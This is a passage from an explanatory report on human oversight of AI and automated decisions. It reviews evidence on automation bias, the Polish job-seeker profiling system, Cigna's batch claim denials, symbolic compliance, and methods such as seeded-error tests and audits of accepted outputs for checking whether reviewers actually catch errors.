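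The evidence so far has not supported that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, where a standard deviation is the usual spread of results within a group. In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

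The formula suggests one reason. As an AI improves, it makes fewer errors for people to catch and produces more correct outputs that they might wrongly change, so an operator whose skills stay the same will eventually make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This avoids some of the problem because neither is checking work that the other does better.

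These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The results varied enormously between experiments, and many of the tasks, such as writing, didn't involve checking a yes/no output. Only a small share of the studies were used for the comparison with AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted data for the 2026 analysis, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Even so, a company can't defend its reviewers by showing that they do better with AI than without it, because they may still be making the AI's decisions worse.

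### Warned about a biased system

Knowing about a fault is more useful if people want to correct it. In an experiment with 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of real applicants for a "job" or a "loan". The job was to add up numbers for five minutes, and the loan was money that the borrower could repay or keep. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked did more sums or repaid more.

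About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, with plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female".

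Professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so neither the warning nor the plus signs made them more selective. Those who decided alone tended to prefer women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

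Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, so blind obedience does not explain this result. The paper concludes that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They had a high override rate but almost no sensitivity to unfairness, because they overrode the AI no more often when it was unfair. Langer and colleagues point out that people can detect unfairness only if somebody has first chosen a standard of fairness, and here nobody told the professionals how much weight to give fairness against results.

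Participants who corrected the generic AI's bias risked losing money, because most would have earned more by following either AI in every choice than they did by making their own decisions. In interviews with 13 participants, interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for more guidance on when to override the AI.

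An online game with small payments can't show how a recruiter would treat a real applicant when her reputation is at stake and the law applies. But the game included an explicit warning about the system's main fault just before the decision, and most workplaces give no such warning. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support that conclusion for overseers who are neither told to be fair nor rewarded for it.

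### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

An explanation could help the operator notice an error, or make a wrong answer more convincing. In the best-known medical experiment, explanations gave little protection. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the study, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians patient cases with predictions from AI models, some of which were systematically biased. Accuracy rose by more than four percentage points when an unbiased model's predictions came with explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, and by about nine points when explanations accompanied them. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that transparency about the model's reasoning did not help mitigate the bias.

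Language models can give explanations in fluent sentences, which might be easier to check than a coloured image. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports an experiment in which physicians diagnosed a case, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and then a third time after seeing its step-by-step reasoning. When the answer was biased, their second diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not correct this. The estimates are far too imprecise to show how large the effect was.

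A larger experiment had a more encouraging result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: an answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning did best. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got an answer with little or no explanation.

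Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses give only partial support for this:

| What the radiologist saw | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Answer with little or no explanation | 25 to 31 per cent |
| List of five diagnoses with reasons | 63 to 80 per cent (for the first on the list) |
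| Answer with step-by-step reasoning | 30 per cent |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those who saw a list, but no more than those who saw almost no explanation. Part of their advantage may have come from the model's accuracy, which was 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a bare answer. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The model got four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format, and the cases it got wrong also varied, so the percentages in the table are not directly comparable.

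The result for lists is surprising because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. A doctor given five diagnoses, each with a plausible reason, may not want to check them all, and the first is the easiest to accept. At least for ranked lists, this result casts doubt on the FDA's older view that single answers carry more risk of automation bias than lists.

A language model's stated reasons may not show how it reached its answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, some outputs gave a correct explanation but a wrong diagnosis. Reading the reasons therefore can't replace checking them against the scan.

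*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) draws on psychological research to identify two main conditions under which explanations reduce over-reliance: using them takes less effort than solving the task alone, and people have a good reason to look closely. The line "two employers" beside the cleaner's score would meet the first condition, but a page of weights for 40 variables would not. The second condition depends on whether anybody at the agency cares that she found the mistake.

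The 2026 meta-analysis also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. But this link comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. It also concerns overall performance, which explanations can raise by leading people to accept more of the AI's correct answers, without helping them reject wrong ones.

### What training and information change

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. That is much more training than most employers will offer under the AI literacy duty in the EU AI Act. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written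 cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The score covers all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice the overall difference.

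Automation bias does not explain all of this loss, because the comparison group had correct answers to look at. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help. A third group with no AI would have shown how many physicians the errors misled. Every participant had also taken the course, so the trial does not show whether physicians would have done worse without it.

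A later trial tested additions to such training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT. This time, all of them received three flawed recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating of how likely it was to be accurate. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

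The researchers added the benchmark figure and the warnings together, so the trial does not show which of them worked. The warnings are the more likely cause. A benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can change how much a physician trusts the AI in general, but it can't show her which of the six recommendations to doubt. The heart-sound participants also had general figures, and still overrode only 58 per cent of the wrong outputs at the end. Warnings about individual outputs do not always work either, since the knee-scan clinicians made mistakes on diagnoses that the screen had marked as uncertain. They might have made more mistakes without the marks, but the study had no group that used the AI without them. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues noted that the benefits of both training and confidence scores seemed inconsistent.

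Knowledge of the subject has clearer support than knowledge of AI. A review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that they rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

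| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so their employers would have seen hardly any difference between them until the AI failed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 residents, also found that more advanced radiology training strongly protected against wrong AI estimates. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment misread more than half of the mammograms.

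The early run of good suggestions may have contributed to this. Spatola reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers later missed even obvious errors. A new employee who learns the work by approving a reliable system's outputs may therefore gain neither the experience nor the suspicion she will need when the system fails.

None of these experiments shows that taking a course about AI, or being told a system's overall accuracy, makes people better at spotting wrong outputs. The best evidence that information can help comes from the traffic-light trial, where physicians learned which recommendations to doubt. The benefits agency could try something similar without a second AI. If it knows that the software miscounts jobs when an employer changes its name, it can mark every file where this has happened and give the officer time to check the payslip.

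## Why does human review become a formality?

Most people in these experiments had time to think and little to lose by disagreeing with the AI. At work, an operator may have a queue to clear and a manager who notices every disagreement. *How Context Matters*, a study of Poland's employment offices, argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected these working conditions. It groups the conditions under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

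### How Polish counsellors used their power to disagree

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the Polish system sorted unemployed people into three profiles by adding up points from 24 questions. The office's records supplied eight of the answers, such as age and time out of work, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from the regular support programmes, and they could not appeal. The system was a simple points formula rather than AI, but the counsellor, like the benefits officer, could accept or change the result it proposed.

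According to ministry data, counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, and only 49.3 per cent had ever changed one. The average counsellor had 234 unemployed people, so this comes to one or two changes each. The same researchers later put the share below 4 per cent, which is still very low.

These figures do not prove that counsellors followed the computer blindly, because counsellors could influence the result before the software calculated it. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 preset answers, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. A counsellor who steers the answers towards the profile she wants has no need to override the result afterwards. But this was a weak safeguard,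 since job seekers could neither see nor correct the answers counsellors ticked.

### Too many cases

The reform gave counsellors a new task without giving the offices more staff. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The following year, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day.

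AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that counsellors seldom overrode the result, mainly because they lacked time. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) links very short decision times to people closely following the algorithm to save mental effort.

Hiring more reviewers would help, but it defeats much of the purpose of buying the software. Suppose the benefits officer spent 12 minutes on each file before the agency had the fraud score, and so cleared 35 a day. If she now reviews each file carefully for ten minutes, she clears 42 a day instead of 210, and nearly all of the saving is gone. A manager who promised the ministry six times the original output can't give her ten minutes per file.

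### Disagreement costs more than agreement

A Polish counsellor who accepted the computer's profile had nothing more to do. If she changed it, she had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Barot describes the same incentive more generally: if people attribute a decision to the algorithm, the person who departs from it takes on a responsibility she could have avoided.

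A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. It assumes that the benefits officer is 80 per cent sure a recommendation is wrong, and it measures in minutes the trouble each choice may cause her.

- If she rejects it, she spends ten minutes on a form. Her manager checks every rejection. There is a 20 per cent chance that hers is a mistake and leads to an hour-long meeting, which adds 12 minutes on average. The total is 22 minutes.
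- If she approves it, a wrong approval would lead to the same meeting, but the agency traces only one in twenty of them back to the officer. The expected cost is 0.80 × 0.05 × 60, or 2.4 minutes.

Approving takes her far less time than rejecting, even though she believes the recommendation is probably wrong. If the agency abolished the form, rejecting would still take her 12 minutes, compared with 2.4 for approving. The two choices would take the same time only if the agency also traced a quarter of all wrong approvals. An officer who cares about claimants may reject the recommendation anyway, but the agency is then depending on her to act against her own interest.

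### Missing information and fading skill

The Polish ministry refused to publish the scoring formula until a court ruled against it in 2016. Even with the formula, counsellors who suspected that a profile was wrong would have struggled to show it, because they had no agreed standard to check it against. By law, a profile was supposed to lead to help that suited the person's needs, but ministry documents show that its staff had first tuned the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in the middle profile and 20 per cent in each of the others.

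Operators also often don't learn how their decisions turned out. If the school cleaner appeals and wins, the letter goes to the appeals department, not to the officer who approved the stop, so she continues to believe that scores of 87 are nearly always right.

Reviewers also lose skill over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks that are hardest to automate. Designers also ask human operators to monitor a system that was installed because it does the job better than people can. The operators get little practice at the work, yet they need to be good at it when the system fails. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The pilots could not respond effectively when systems failed, partly because they had relied on the automation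 and did not understand it well enough.

An officer at the benefits agency who assessed claims by hand for twenty years can probably still do so, but one who joined last year may only ever have approved or rejected recommendations. Loss of skill cannot explain much of what happened in Poland, however, because reviews there were already hurried in the year the system started. Workload and incentives can make review a formality much sooner than loss of skill does.

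### Rules that reward the presence of a reviewer

Some legal rules give organisations a reason to have a human reviewer even if she changes nothing. Under the GDPR, an organisation can gain from a nominal reviewer if outsiders mistake her part in the decision for a real one. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study made that mistake about their own managers. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could gain by saying its system had a "human in the loop" without being more specific.

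The American health insurer Cigna became the best-known example of reviewers signing off on decisions without examining them. Under insurance rules in many US states, doctors are expected to examine a claim before the insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described a system called PxDx, which compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Where they did not match, a doctor could reject the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

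Cigna replied that the system is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost services. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. Patients sued in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge ruled on whether the claims were legally sufficient, not on whether the allegations were true.

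Cigna has a point that these denials did not block care, since the patients had already had their tests. But a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay the bill. And if comparing two codes requires no medical judgement, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim seems to have added nothing except formal compliance with a rule requiring a doctor's review.

### Why outsiders may accept the form

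An organisation gains from empty review only as long as courts, regulators and auditors accept it. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in employment discrimination law. US civil rights law prohibited discrimination but left open what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with what she called *symbolic structures*, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), she argues that personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures until they seemed the obvious way to comply. Judges then began to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so the organisations regulated by the law helped to decide what it meant.

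The same process can affect rules on AI oversight, because the organisations that have to comply decide much of what terms such as "meaningful" and "appropriate and proportionate" mean. The benefits agency might interpret them as requiring a named reviewer, a half-hour course and a log. If consultants sell the same package to every other agency, an inspector may come to see it as normal good practice.

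Edelman's last step, in which courts accept the structures, has not clearly happened with AI. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to take Uber's word that its review team did more than symbolic work, and the ICO looked at how hiring managers actually used their dashboards. These are only a few decisions, though, and the oversight duties in the EU AI Act do not apply yet. Deference may instead arrive through technical standards, which industry experts help to write. The judges Edelman studied gradually came to defer, whereas harmonised standards carry a presumption of compliance, a form of deference, from the start. This need not be bad, because a good standard could require evidence that oversight works, and Edelman did not think that every symbolic structure was empty.

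Michael Power, a professor of accounting, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors may not notice when compliance is only formal. An auditor usually can't observe directly whether a school teaches well, so she checks the school's quality-control system. The school then puts effort into making that system easy to audit. Its paperwork may stop reflecting what happens in the classroom, which Power called *decoupling*. Or teachers may start doing whatever the auditor can count, which he called *colonisation*.

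Decoupling and colonisation could both happen in the benefits office. If auditors check only that each file has a reviewer's name and a completed "reasons" box, officers can paste "income mismatch" into the box and carry on as before, which is decoupling. If auditors reward long, well-written reasons, the result may be colonisation, with officers spending their two minutes writing instead of reading the payslip.

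Power's theory fits less well where an auditor can examine the decisions themselves. An auditor can often find the correct answer to a wrong fraud score in the case file, but can rarely check the quality of teaching this way. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit examined police officers' conduct rather than paperwork and found that they followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That rate does not by itself prove that the officers deferred to the system.

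### The case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies and found two main flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Second, if overseers can't catch an algorithm's errors, promising oversight gives false reassurance and makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable without fixing its problems. Agencies and their vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

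Green therefore wants to move from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public must then be able to review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Green's first point is too strong as a claim about all human review, since the clinicians reading knee scans improved considerably on a fairly accurate AI. But his proposal does not depend on oversight failing everywhere. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, it is reasonable to ask an agency to show which kind it has. Under his proposal, the Polish ministry would have had to explain why it could expect a counsellor with 234 clients and a five-minute interview to correct the computer.

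The proposal has weaknesses. A small town with three benefits officers can't easily run an experiment on them, so it would probably borrow evidence from a place that uses different software. The written justification could also become one of Edelman's symbolic structures, a report that consultants produce and nobody on the council reads. And public approval suits governments better than banks or insurers, which make many of the decisions at issue.

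The EDPS reached a similar diagnosis in its 2025 paper by listing assumptions that people make about human oversight and that often prove wrong. The table gives all twelve, with an example or reason for each from the EDPS:

| Mistaken assumption | What can happen instead |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
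| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise a case as unusual, or may have no way to hand it over |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A recommendation shapes the options before the person weighs them |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change it |
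| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override an automatic control they poorly understood |
| Operators have suitable means to override | Polish counsellors had the option but not the time, training or clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice |
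| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it hit a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked towards targets for volume |

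These examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it does. Few lawmakers would explicitly defend the twelve statements, so they are more useful as questions to put to an agency that plans to rely on a reviewer. The EDPS also advises deployers to treat a system as if it acted alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to protect people accordingly. The benefits agency would then have to ask what would happen to claimants if the officer approved every recommendation, and whether the software was good enough to be used that way.

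In a conceptual paper with no new data, Wilson and colleagues blame some of the false reassurance on the phrase "human in the loop". They trace the idea of a loop to control engineering, where a sensor reports on a machine, a controller responds, and the response changes what the sensor reports next. A person who supervises a remote robot can be part of that loop. But when a bank's software scores a loan application, information from many sources leads to a decision that does not normally return to those sources, so the loan officer is not part of a loop.

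The paper also distinguishes two everyday meanings of "in the loop". Someone whose colleagues keep them in the loop receives information and usually doesn't need to act, while someone in a control loop is there to act. A company can use the phrase to suggest that its staff are there to act when they are only kept informed. The paper calls this *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. It advises readers who see the phrase to ask how the human affects decisions and what evidence there is for that effect.

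That is good advice, but replacing the metaphor would not achieve much by itself. Baum and Laux use "in the loop" precisely, to mean that nothing happens until a person approves. A company that gave up the phrase could advertise "meaningful human oversight" instead.

### Who takes the blame?

When a review fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to identify. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over the technology, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

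The Uber crash in the table happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and killed the pedestrian. US accident investigators faulted the driver's distraction, but they also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure she watched the road. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's idea applies even though the driver was partly at fault, because she bore nearly all of the legal consequences of a failure that Uber had helped to cause by assigning one person to watch a car that almost always drove itself.

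Green sees the same pattern in Detroit, where officials attributed the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams to poor detective work. The detectives did work badly, but blaming only them ignored whether the police should have run such a poor image through face-recognition software at all. The EDPS recommends that organisations examine the whole arrangement when looking for the causes of a failure. If a controller misses an alarm, for example, investigators should ask why the system produced more alarms than anyone could handle.

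Professional ethics suggests instead that professionals cannot delegate their duty to a machine any more than to a trainee. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, and the judges in *Ayinde* and *Flycatcher* did not accept a chatbot's mistake as an excuse. If professionals could delegate their duty, clients and patients would have nobody to hold to account, and professionals would have less reason to check the machine's work.

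This reply is persuasive where the professional can refuse. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* chose his own tools and could have read the cases. Cigna designed the procedures its doctors worked under, but they were licensed physicians who could decline to sign a denial if they couldn't review the claim properly. Some would have risked their jobs by refusing, which makes Cigna more to blame but doesn't entirely excuse the doctors. The benefits officer has no licence to protect, did not choose the software and can't slow the queue. If she stops at every doubtful file, the agency will probably replace her with someone faster.

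Holding a professional responsible doesn't prevent others from being held responsible too. In *Ayinde*, the judges also put duties on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers. A court or regulator that punishes a reviewer can ask in the same proceedings who set her workload.

### What procedure is good for

Procedural rules can still be useful, and one helped end the Polish system. Poland's audit office had found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since it scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers and disabled people in the third profile. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called it useless in their daily work. But according to AlgorithmWatch, the Human Rights Commissioner's main argument before the constitutional court was that the law passed by parliament, not a government regulation, should have set out which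 data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019. A judge could establish this formal defect by reading two legal texts, whereas deciding whether the profiles were fair would have required statistics and a definition of fairness.

The register of changes discouraged counsellors from disagreeing, but without it nobody would know that they changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles. The benefits agency's log could be just as revealing if it recorded when each officer opened and closed a file. But it would help the cleaner only if someone outside the agency could get the log and had a reason to read it. In Poland, the ministry released the scoring rules only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had taken it to court.

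Procedural rules are also easy to verify, but this is an advantage only while faking a step takes about as much effort as doing it. A ten-minute minimum doesn't meet this condition, because an officer can wait ten minutes without reading the file. Suppose the agency instead requires the officer to type in the monthly income shown on the payslip. An auditor can check that entry almost as easily as a timer, and the officer can't get it right without opening the payslip. In the cleaner's case, the officer would have typed a figure half as large as the one in the tax records.

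Predictability matters most to organisations that want to comply but don't know how. A small employer can follow a rule that two people must read every rejected application, but it may have to pay a lawyer to learn what "meaningful" involvement requires. A clear rule also holds competitors to the same standard. These benefits shrink when the system changes faster than the rule, because the employer may keep checking for a fault that the provider fixed two versions ago.

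Procedures can be designed to allow for reviewers and their employers sometimes failing. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, based on the idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. The proposal includes rotating overseers, having several people decide together, letting those affected go to court, and publishing the results of tests of human oversight. An agency could adopt all of these measures only as a formality, but published test results would at least make it harder to hide that its reviewers catch no errors.

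Finally, a required step can become a habit. The best-known evidence comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that the death rate after operations fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths after hospitals across the province were later required to adopt such checklists, although the hospitals reported using them in almost every operation.

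Researchers disagree about why the results differed. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, and the first study had no comparison group. But one plausible explanation is that the eight hospitals trained their teams and got them to use the checklist properly, while some of Ontario's surgical teams only ticked the boxes. An officer who has ten minutes per file, and who is told when her check of a payslip saves someone's income, may keep checking payslips after the agency drops the rule. If she has two minutes and never hears the outcome, she is more likely to learn the quickest way to fill in the box.

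## How can anyone test whether oversight works?

Ontario's hospitals could report how often they used the surgical checklist, but not how well they used it. Anyone who inspects AI oversight has the same difficulty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check an organisation's compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor can go through a checklist, which costs little but may not reveal whether oversight works. Or researchers can run an experiment on the people who oversee the system, which costs much more but shows how many errors they catch.

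The sample checklist covers whether the overseer has received adequate training, whether someone has warned her about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. The benefits agency could have ticked every item on the day its officer stopped the school cleaner's payment. In an experiment, the officer and her colleagues would work with the software for a set period while researchers counted the wrong recommendations they noticed and corrected.

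Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments take expertise that few organisations have, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments. But they warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible. Harmonised standards, which might settle the matter, are still in development.

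They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That would not have helped the cleaner, because the checklist would have given a clear but wrong result. It would be better to choose organisations for experiments at random or by how much harm their errors could do, so that even an agency with perfect paperwork might face an experiment.

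### From a checklist item to a test

An agency can test whether an officer "has received adequate training" once someone decides what she should be able to do afterwards. Suppose the agency takes 20 closed files for which it knows the right decision. The software's recommendation is wrong in five of them, including two in which an employer changed its name. The officer has her usual two minutes per file to accept or reject the recommendation. The agency could call the training adequate if officers typically reject at least four of the five wrong recommendations and no more than one of the 15 right ones.

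The agency should justify those thresholds by the harm each kind of mistake does. It should also test officers before the course, using different files, because an officer who catches four errors both times did not learn that skill from the course. If she fails with two minutes per file but passes with ten, she needs more time rather than more training.

Awareness of automation bias is harder to test, but the agency can measure how much a recommendation sways its officers. It could give 40 officers the same closed file. Half would see a recommendation to stop the payment, and the other half would see a recommendation to continue it. If 14 officers in the first group stop the payment and six in the second group do, the recommendation changed the decision of about four officers in ten. Some influence is reasonable when the software is usually right, but the recommendation should make almost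 no difference if the payslip in the file settles the question.

Other requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues point out that no organisation can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an auditor would first have to choose one.

### What the official checklists measure

Two data protection authorities have published more detailed lists. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, helps EU institutions assess their own arrangements, though the EDPS says it is not a formal compliance test. In the UK, the ICO's audit toolkit includes *Human review*, which lists ways to meet the ICO's expectations and some further options. The table sorts items from the two lists by what they measure.

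| Item | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The organisation has documented who oversees the system | Paperwork |
| Staff take training on the system's limits | Paperwork, unless the training ends in a test |
| Reviewers have a maximum or manageable workload | Working conditions, which an auditor can check against the length of the files |
| Reviewers log each override and their reasons | What reviewers did, but not whether they were right |
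| The organisation tracks how often reviewers override | What reviewers did, but not whether they were right |
| Auditors examine a sample of decisions, such as 10 per cent | Performance if they work out the right answer themselves, otherwise paperwork |
| Operators sometimes decide cases without the system | Performance, but only the operators' own skill |
| The organisation tracks the share of errors that reviewers detect | Performance, if it knows which outputs were wrong |
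| The organisation plants anomalies and records how accurately and quickly operators respond | Performance |

The EDPS list includes planted anomalies, provided they don't harm operators' performance or affect anyone outside. The ICO's nearest equivalent is optional: "mystery shopping exercises" that provide deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. The ICO doesn't explain how these would work. One reading is that the officer rejects a recommendation, then receives a false message that another database confirms the second job. If she changes her mind despite the payslip, her disagreement was a weak check on the AI. This would test whether she sticks to a sound judgement, not whether she notices an error in the first place.

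Good results on these items don't justify using a bad system. The EDPS advises institutions not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

### Why override rates mislead

The number of overrides doesn't show how many errors a reviewer caught, though an organisation may be tempted to measure performance this way because overrides can be counted automatically. Suppose software produces 1,000 yes/no outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 50. One reads the files and catches 40 of the wrong outputs. The other picks 50 outputs at random, which would catch two or three of the wrong ones on average.

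| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Right outputs rejected | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | about 95 |

The careful reviewer cuts the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 20, while the random one nearly doubles it. A manager might still think both are doing well, because both have an override rate of 5 per cent, the same as the software's error rate.

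Changes in the override rate are no easier to interpret. If it falls from 5 to 2 per cent, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A target would make things worse, because an officer who had to reject 5 per cent of her 210 daily files could choose the ten or so that were quickest to reject.

An auditor can learn more from the outputs that reviewers accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking for rubber-stamping by auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the AI. In the example, each reviewer accepted 950 outputs, including 10 wrong ones for the careful reviewer and about 47 for the random one. If an auditor properly reinvestigated 100 acceptances from each, she would expect to find about one error by the careful reviewer and five by the random one. Real errors are too rare for a quick check of a few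 files to be enough. Even the full audit of 200 files, which would take 100 hours at half an hour per file, could by chance fail to show a clear difference between the reviewers.

### How to run a seeded-error test

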